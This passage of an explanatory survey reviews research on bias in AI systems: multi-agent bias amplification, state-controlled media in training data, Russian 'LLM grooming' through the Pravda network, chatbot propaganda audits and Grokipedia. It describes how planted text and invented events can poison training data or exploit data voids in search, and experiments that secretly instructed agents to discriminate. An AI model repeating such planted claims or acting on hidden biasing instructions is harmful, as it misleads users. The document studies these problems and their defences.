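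In a trial particularly relevant to systems that retrieve text, researchers added to a visa case a sentence saying that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. Without the sentence, a Gemini model gave the three applicants probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With it, the first agent gave the youngest applicant 0.6 and the oldest 0.1, and the second agent raised the youngest to 0.7, where it stayed. Most of the bias therefore came from the added sentence, and the other agents did not correct it.

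In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict which students would fail a course, and secretly instructed some of the agents to favour women or men in borderline cases. They scored the bias by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction cut women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raised men's from 30% to 35%, the score would be 0.15.

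The simplest system was a single agent that made the prediction. The most complex one added an agent that explained patterns in the data, an ordinary statistical program that also made a prediction, and an agent that acted as judge. If the predicting agent and the statistical program agreed, the system used the program's figure, and if they disagreed, the judge decided. These are the scores for mathematics students when the instruction was to favour women:

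| Model | One biased agent working alone | Complex system: sum of the effects of biasing each agent separately | Complex system: all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that biased agents can do more harm together than the sum of what they do separately. That happened with Gemini 3 and, by a small margin, with GPT-5.4, but with the other three models the combined harm was less than the sum. Even when all its agents were biased, the complex system was about half as biased as one agent alone for Claude, and less than half as biased for DeepSeek and Qwen.

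The statistical program probably provided much of the protection, because it never received the secret instruction. When only the predicting agent was biased, the system that included the program had a 74% lower average score than one with just the predicting and explaining agents. The protection weakened when the judge was biased too, since the judge settles disagreements. In the mathematics data, instructions to favour women had more effect than instructions to favour men, and the reverse was true for a course in Portuguese. Wu and colleagues attribute this to which group passed more often, so a bias may spread more easily when the data seem to support it.

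### Why a small preference can take over a group

Physicists have a model of how magnets align that also describes agents who copy one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied it to language models. Suppose agents choose between two options, and let *m* be the share who choose the favoured option minus the share who choose the other. In its simplest form, the rule for the next round is

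new *m* = tanh((*J* × *m* + *h*) ÷ *T*)

Here *h* is each agent's own slight preference, *J* is how strongly agents conform to the group, and *T* is how random their choices are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

With conformity *J* = 1, bias *h* = 0.05 and randomness *T* = 0.5, an agent choosing alone picks the favoured option 55% of the time. Once the agents read one another's choices, that share rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds. With *T* = 2, the share starts at 51% and never exceeds 53%. The tipping point is at *J* = *T*, although the change is more gradual in a small group.

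Okawa found roughly this pattern when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discussed which shares to buy. At low temperatures, the agents agreed within a round or two on portfolios concentrated in the United States, and their returns were worse. At higher temperatures, the initial bias had less effect. Groups of different agents also shifted less abruptly, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that mixing models reduced the problem but did not solve it.

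Testing each agent alone may not reveal what a group will do. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that agents with no apparent preference between two words could still develop a shared preference as they interacted. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), some groups of 24 agents settled on the word that individual agents had initially disfavoured. The effects were mild for a GPT model and strong for a Llama model.

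None of these experiments had agents write encyclopedia entries, but they suggest how to organize such work. If one agent drafts a biography and three others read its reasoning before they comment, they form the kind of chain that tends to exaggerate. It would be better for each reviewer to judge the sources before seeing anyone else's opinion, and for the system to check claims against something outside the group, as the statistical program did. A database can be used to check dates and offices held, but not whether someone is important enough for an article, because the agents would have little besides one another's opinions on which to base that decision.

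### People who learn from a biased system

People may also adopt an AI system's bias and then write the text that trains the next system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reproduced much of this loop in a laboratory. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

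The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people then did the task and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 51% of the time at the start of this stage and 61% by the end. They gave these answers before seeing the program's response to that set of faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the program.

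The bias did not grow when people took the program's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the program but only 11% of disagreements with a person. People also learned less of the bias, reaching 55%, when they saw the program's answers but believed they came from a human.

Another test explains why the program exaggerated. Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias towards "more sad", and it learned a bias of 3%. Then they trained it on random answers with the same 3% bias, and it answered "more sad" every time. The faces no longer helped it predict the answers, so "more sad" was always the best guess. Similarly, if a model's only information is that 70% of the people in a job are men, its best guess is always the most likely word. If language models behave like this program, they will exaggerate most about people they have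 little other information about.

The third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time, although men of any race make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and then chose again. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead did not choose white men more often the second time.

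The experiments used faces and moving dots, which are very different from encyclopedia articles, and the researchers did not test how long the effects lasted. The same loop can also make people more accurate, as it did when they judged the direction of moving dots with an accurate program. They noticed this program's influence more than a biased program's, although the biased program affected them just as much.

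### Good scores on standard tests

Many newer models show little bias on standard tests. When Li and colleagues gave single models an older test, with yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, they found bias in only 9% to 11% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 hardly changed its predictions in most conditions, even when instructed to discriminate. This is progress, because a model that resists such an instruction is also less likely to pass on another agent's prejudice. But Gemini 3 was easy to bias, so progress depends on the developer as well as on how new the model is.

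The tests also miss some biases. If a model approves nearly everyone, yes-or-no questions cannot show whom it would pick if it had to choose one person. Averages can hide opposite biases. ChatGPT gave young women higher scores than young men and older men higher scores than older women, so a test that ignored age could have found little difference between the sexes. A model may also describe a group favorably but give harsher judgments of people who write in that group's dialect.

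In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied several models with public weights. They found an internal pattern that represents how competent a user seems, and changing it altered the models' answers, including in a hiring task. A user's gender, race and social class affected this pattern even where ordinary tests found no difference in how the model treated people. The models therefore still contained the stereotype, although the researchers had to change the pattern themselves to show that it could influence answers. Their intervention does not establish how often the stereotype influences answers in normal use. A model that keeps a stereotype out of its answers is still better for readers than one that repeats it.

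## How state-controlled and planted text reaches AI answers

The stereotypes in those experiments came from many writers who never coordinated. A government that controls its country's press can make hundreds of newspapers print the same sentences and can keep criticism out. Language models learn from the resulting text, whether or not the government had AI in mind. Others publish text mainly so that AI systems will pick it up. Researchers have better evidence that ordinary press control influences AI answers than that planted text does.

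### Scripted news in a training collection

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to trace state-controlled text from Chinese newspapers to chatbots' answers. They accept that each result could have a more benign explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. Some of these articles had appeared in commercial newspapers. They added almost 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call all this text "state-coordinated media" because people sometimes use the word "propaganda" just to attack media they oppose.

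Next they looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training collection based on Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They broke each document into runs of five words and measured how many runs it shared with each state article. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in the document × runs in the article)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For example, a web page with 400 runs would match an article with 100 if they shared 40. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95%.

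About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, but was close to the average for football and the weather.

When the researchers searched for wording from both sources in the same way, state-coordinated text matched 12 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia's text did. The overall share is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia (0.04%), but that comparison is less fair because it counts any page that shares some wording with state articles, and for Wikipedia counts only pages on its own site.

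A match shows where official wording has spread, but not whether the writer agrees with it, since a page that quotes an official statement to attack it would also count. Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article, and only 12% come from a known government or news site. Official phrases have evidently spread across the Chinese web, so a developer could not remove them just by excluding official sites.

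State media are also easier for developers to collect. They often publish without a paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their articles out of AI systems.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what their models remembered. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it wrote nearly the same second half. (If the second half had 20 characters, fewer than eight changes had to be enough to correct the model's version.)

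The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were very probably in their training data. The test does not show which sites the phrases came from, or whether they affected the opinions in the models' answers, since a model can complete a slogan and still produce arguments against it.

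### Adding scripted articles to a small model

To look for an effect on opinions, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, one set for each copy of the model:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar subjects and from the same years
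- ordinary web pages without the state phrasing

The researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 documents, trained each one to answer questions using English examples, and asked it 144 political questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the added documents.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original version and one trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is, while one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

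All three sets of documents, including the ordinary web pages, made the answers more favourable, so some of the 80% comes from training on more Chinese text of any sort. The gap between scripted news and the other two sets is better evidence that the scripts affect the answers.

This is the only one of the six studies that can show cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. But it may overstate the effect, because the researchers trained the model on the scripted articles last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely either experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

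The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese, which shares many of its characters. This pattern suggested a way to test commercial models without access to their internals.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants judged which answer in each pair was more favourable without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

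They chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. GPT-3.5 was therefore not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers then used AI judges to test more models and found larger gaps in larger models. The judges preferred the Chinese answer 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus; for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 73% and 84%. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

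These comparisons cannot show where the difference comes from. Some people in China may avoid criticizing the Communist Party online because they fear punishment, and others sincerely support it, so Chinese text would probably be more favourable even without scripts. A more favourable answer is also not necessarily less accurate. The judges compared the answers with each other, not with the facts, and some of the English answers may have been too harsh.

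The gap also appeared when Waight and colleagues used questions from real people. They took 822 requests from Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all about Xi Jinping or the Party. In a separate sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work. If people publish these texts under their own names, the model's slant returns to the public record as their own view.

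### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. It covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Each country's press therefore probably supplies much of the national-language text about its politics. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

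The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text they have online. Waight and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it was not caused by some languages producing more favorable answers in general. The pattern also mostly held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. The study leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Arabic, where several governments influence the text at once.

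Censorship could also explain the result, not just scripting, since a controlled press publishes much less criticism than a free one. Censorship would be harder to correct, because a developer can filter out scripted articles but cannot restore criticism that nobody was allowed to print.

Official text can also be useful. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models in a similar way. A parent who asks when a child needs a vaccine would want the national authority's answer.

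### The rerun on current models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and its models were obsolete by the end. The researchers therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held. In *Model Audit*, one of the pages they published with the paper, every commercial model described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again shows more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

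According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models also complete more of the state phrases than older ones did. Some of this increase may come from changes in the method. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and their output was scored on the best match anywhere in it. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases in the same model is more reliable, since both were tested the same way.

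The new cross-national test also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which the original test counted. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third, so the models' results are based on different sets of questions.

A comparison between languages also misses any slant that a model has in both. In the original paper, an AI judge found the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. A model that praises the government equally in Chinese and English would have no gap at all. (DeepSeek works under Chinese regulation, so its developers may have added some of this slant.)

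Tests of balance between American parties could miss the problem too. Anthropic reports a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026). A model could get that score and still describe the Vietnamese government more favorably in Vietnamese than in other languages.

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models, but they expect governments to start if they haven't already.

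### The Pravda network

One Russian operation, which researchers call the Pravda network, is probably trying to get its text into AI answers. In February 2024 a French government agency exposed the network of more than 190 websites, which spread pro-Russian material across Europe in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers conclude that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

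Planted text can reach an answer through a web search or through the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for evidence of the training route. The Common Crawl web archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny number for an archive that collects roughly 2 billion pages a month.

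DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these articles, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, so it tested older material instead. It gave the model the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model wrote the rest almost word for word. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

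DFRLab's own results do not support its confidence that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, since they show that a large number of archived pages can leave no detectable trace. Developers also filter the archive before training on it. Smaller developers who filter less are probably at more risk.

### Why the audits disagree

There is more evidence about chatbots that search the web, but the results seem to contradict each other. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers.

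*LLMs grooming or data voids?* objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a story as false. In April 2025, the study put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers, mostly from Microsoft's Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

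All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that hardly any other site covered, and none in answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers attributed the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argued that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the links should have appeared for many kinds of question.

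That argument counts against the idea that the network has changed models' answers in general. It is weaker against the idea that planted text reaches answers through search, because planted text is most likely to be found where there is little other coverage. An operator can create such a gap by inventing an event, since no honest reporter will have covered it. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and in Lawfare an editor at NewsGuard also described data voids as gaps that disinformation exploits.

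Larger audits followed in 2026. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro asked five leading models 6,000 questions that a program generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They criticize earlier audits in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) for asking few questions, not explaining how they chose them, and ignoring how much a model's answers vary.

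The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports the results. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the Global Disinformation Index, covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The index, which rates websites for disinformation risk, deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore.

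| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, both well known and obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organization | About 17% supported the claim; another 31% used it without naming its origin |
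| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream media do not cover | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) stated it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin claims and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin claims, and fewer still on ordinary questions |

Much of the disagreement comes from the audits' different questions and counting methods. GDI looked for weak spots, while many of Greene and Shapiro's questions resembled ordinary searches. GDI's 70% also includes answers that repeated a claim to cast doubt on it. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reports the even more alarming finding that AI systems usually cite propaganda when asked about international conflicts. But it counts citations, and an answer can cite a source without supporting its claims.

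Greene and Shapiro's figures are the best guide to what most people see when they ask about the war. But an encyclopedia has to cover minor officials and small villages as well as famous events. An AI agent writing entries on those officials and villages would often be working in a data void, so GDI's results may be closer to what it would produce.

No company's chatbot did best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

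NewsGuard found that chatbots were more likely to repeat pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin than in English, and attributed this to the sources available in each language. But a model's language does not always predict whose claims it repeats. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models adapted from the same base for different communities. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. The mix of training text and the question format had more influence than the model's intended audience.

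### Why blocking sites is not enough

Chatbots often read known propaganda sites, although blocking those sites is an obvious defence. A Reporters Without Borders investigation, covered in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), found that most chatbots give users access to material from EU-sanctioned Russian state outlets.

GDI tried blocking 191 sites in Claude's searches. Without the block, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included those sites, and with it only one did. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often with the block as without it, in 10 answers in one version and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the block did not solve the problem.

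In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. Most of the marked results came from sites that were not on a list of known propaganda outlets, because mainstream sites carried the narratives too.

Judging each page by its content works better but still produces many mistakes. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, which is what a detector would get if it found 73% of the propaganda pages and 73% of its warnings were right. Smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it. A filter that made this mistake would remove fact-checks along with the propaganda, making the data void worse.

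TildeOpen's developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because most of it comes from a country where the law restricts what people can publish. This should reduce Russian state influence on the model, but it must also remove some honest Russian writing on the filtered topics.

### Whether repetition launders the text or exposes it

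Waight and colleagues worry that language models launder state-controlled text by turning it into apparently neutral information with no visible source. Brandon Stewart, one of the team, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that models "separate the message from the messenger". This is an example of the lost sources that Ozturkcan describes, in which readers cannot see that the source is a government.

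Some of this laundering happened before AI was involved. Readers of a commercial newspaper in China could not easily tell which articles the government had scripted, and phrases from those articles then spread to ordinary web pages. In one way, models have made this influence easier to see. Researchers questioned models in 37 languages about political rulers, which they could not have done with millions of newspaper readers, and the answers varied with press freedom. This supports the view that learning systems can expose flaws in the human record.

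Finding the pattern took thousands of paired questions, though. Someone in Turkmenistan who asks a question in Turkmen gets only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

When a chatbot answers from search results, it can show readers where a claim came from. In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but according to GDI they had not. When asked about the report, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation, which left readers better informed than the original report did. Mistral was asked eight times and gave inconsistent answers. It sometimes stated that Russia had taken the village, sometimes attributed the claim to the ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes found no evidence for it.

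An answer that repeats a claim can make it look credible or show readers that it is doubtful, depending on whether the model names the source and checks for confirmation. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude questioned or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Developers can measure how often their models do this and improve it.

A favourable tone towards Xi Jinping that a model picked up in pretraining may come from millions of pages, most of them not on official sites, so the model has no single source to name. The most it could do is warn users that a government controls much of the press in their language.

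Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap between answers in different languages by translating every question behind the scenes. If it translated them all into English, someone in Turkmenistan who asked about the country would get an answer based mainly on what English-speaking writers think of it, and researchers would lose the comparison that revealed the state's influence.

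## Whether an AI-written encyclopedia is less biased: the record of Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 to correct the slant that Elon Musk saw in Wikipedia. It is the largest test so far of the claim that using AI to write an encyclopedia can remove bias. xAI alone controls the model that writes the entries, the model's instructions and the process for correcting entries, so its choices affect the whole encyclopedia.

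Most Grokipedia entries have a human-written counterpart on Wikipedia, which makes comparison easy. But a difference between the two does not show which is more biased. To judge that, researchers need an outside standard, and they have used several.

### How Grok writes an entry

xAI has not published its method. Musk said programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, change and delete material, according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. The finished entries carry a label saying that Grok has fact-checked them.

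Grok probably works from pages it retrieves, not just from memory. *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia generated from a language model's knowledge, lists several signs of this. One published Grokipedia entry still contained the model's exchanges with its search tools. Other entries merged people who share a name, including a politician and a basketball player, as a program might if it searched for the name and used every result. In a check of individual claims, 79.1% of Grokipedia's were true and 1.8% false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for LLMpedia. The check presumably could not settle the rest.

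Grokipedia also took its choice of subjects from Wikipedia. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, modelled which Wikipedia articles had an entry on Grokipedia soon after its launch. With other features held constant, the chance of an entry rose from 0.5% for an article with few readers to 83% for one with very many. The launch version therefore favoured the subjects that English Wikipedia's readers already looked up, and it could do little to fill the gaps in what Wikipedia's editors had chosen to cover. Grokipedia has since grown from about 885,000 entries to more than 6 million, all in English.

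### Entries copied and entries rewritten

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 entries, almost the entire site, within three days of Grokipedia's launch. In *What did Elon change?*, they report that 56% of the entries had a footer crediting Wikipedia as the source of the text. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organization behind Wikipedia, but did this work independently.

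To measure how much Grok had changed each article, researchers split the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions into short passages, turned the passages into vectors and compared them. The average similarity was 0.90 for entries with the footer and 0.77 for the rest. Some entries without the footer were also copies. The entry on the Mejia power station in India repeated Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

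Grok rewrote entries on contested subjects more often than others. The footer was missing from 93% of 2,056 entries on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, compared with 44% of all entries. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references and recent editing disputes. The most popular articles were more likely to stay unchanged, other things being equal.

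This explains why a study of heavily edited articles found much less copying. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles to Grokipedia entries. They combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style into one score. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, with 34% very similar and 66% clearly different.

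In the second group, the Grokipedia entries averaged 8,983 words and the Wikipedia articles 6,915. The Grokipedia entries were also much harder to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, readers would need about 17 years of schooling to understand them, compared with 11 for Wikipedia.

Grok copied more than half of the launch version from Wikipedia, along with any bias in those articles, so that part of Grokipedia could not have been much less biased than Wikipedia. The case that AI authorship reduces bias therefore depends on the entries that Grok rewrote.

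### More citations, but fewer per thousand words

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia in total, while Mohammadi and Yasseri found that it had fewer references per 1,000 words (20, compared with Wikipedia's 35). The two findings can both be right because they use different measures.

Suppose Wikipedia has a 500-word article with 10 references, and Grok expands it to 2,300 words with 30 references. The number of references triples, but the rate falls from 20 to 13 per 1,000 words.

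The studies also covered different articles. Multiplying the average length by the average reference rate in Mohammadi and Yasseri's sample gives roughly 220 references per Wikipedia article and roughly 160 per Grokipedia entry. This estimate suggests that Grokipedia had fewer references in total for these famous subjects, as well as a lower rate. Its large lead across the whole site must then come from less prominent subjects, where Wikipedia's articles are often short and have few references.

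The rate is more useful to a reader who wants to check a claim, because it indicates how much text depends on each source. A large total can still be valuable on a subject where Wikipedia cites almost nothing, if the sources are good.

### Which sources Grok trusts

Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list of 880 websites that Wikipedia's editors have often discussed and rated.

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
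|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

At least one blacklisted source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's entries and 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Some of that gap is due to length, because longer entries have more citations and so more chances to include a blacklisted one. This does not affect the shares in the table.

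The list comes from the editors whom Musk and Larry Sanger accuse of bias, but Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from expert ratings. Sites with high scores made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites with very low scores made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's, but this was three times their share on Wikipedia and came to 12,522 citations, including 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite.

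Grok's 100 most-cited sites included 19 academic sites and 29 news outlets, compared with 2 and 40 for Wikipedia. Someone who distrusts journalists might reasonably prefer Grok's mix, but it also relied more on social media and other sites where users post their own material.

Grokipedia also cited state-controlled media. It had 2,903 citations to China's *Global Times* and 778 to Iran's Press TV, while Wikipedia had at most one to each by Triedman and Mantzarlis's count. Grokipedia had another 6,369 citations to *Swarajya*, a right-wing Indian magazine. Most of the research concerns Grokipedia's position in American politics, but a reader in Delhi or Taipei may care more about these sources.

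Grokipedia cited conversations with Grok in about 1,050 places. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, took a claim from a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Anyone can therefore supply the encyclopedia with a source by sharing such a conversation publicly, and Grok may cite its own guess as evidence.

Grokipedia can add a bad citation even to an entry copied from Wikipedia. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that the entry on the Canadian singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for a sentence about her father's death in 2021, for which Grok cited an article from 2017.

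### The politics of the news sources

Mohammadi and Yasseri examined whether Grok had changed the political balance of Wikipedia's sources. They scored each news outlet on a left-right scale, averaged the scores of the outlets cited in each article, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's.

The political leaning of the sources changed little in the very similar pairs. In the different pairs, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right on average, though many individual entries had sources further to the left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was not among these three, although it was one of the subjects where the texts differed most.

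The sources still leaned left overall. An earlier version of *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) put the average for the most-cited outlets at about 25% left on Grokipedia and 31% left on Wikipedia, where 100% is the furthest left possible. By this measure alone, Grokipedia is slightly more balanced, and Musk could fairly claim a small success.

But the measure covers only news outlets, and an outlet's politics are a weak guide to what an entry says. An entry can cite a conservative newspaper for the date of a funeral, or a liberal one for a quotation that reflects badly on a liberal. Citing outlets that are closer to the political centre on average also does not make an entry more accurate. Researchers had to assess the text to find out how the entries treat people.

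### Four AI judges and 1,394 politicians

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared how the two encyclopedias describe people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They used political scientists' ratings of each politician's party on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and equality for LGBT people. They then asked four language models to rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

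All four models, including the one that writes Grokipedia, judged Wikipedia's articles neutral more often.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia entries rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

When the judges found bias, it favoured the politician more often than not, especially on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's entries were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, with ratings rising by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right. On Wikipedia, economic policy had no clear effect. Support for LGBT equality went with slightly more favourable articles on Wikipedia (0.08 points) and slightly less favourable ones on Grokipedia (−0.10). Together, the nine scales accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's,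 so a politician's views made more difference on Grokipedia.

Grokipedia did not simply favour the far right. Politicians from parties committed to free elections and democratic norms also got more favourable entries.

The study started with a list of ministers from 177 countries, but the sample it analyzed is less global. Vlahos and colleagues had party ratings for 6,846 politicians but found usable pairs of articles for only 1,394, mostly because the others lacked an entry on one or both sites. The results therefore cover only ministers well known enough to have an English article, which most ministers on the list are not.

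### How far to trust an AI judge

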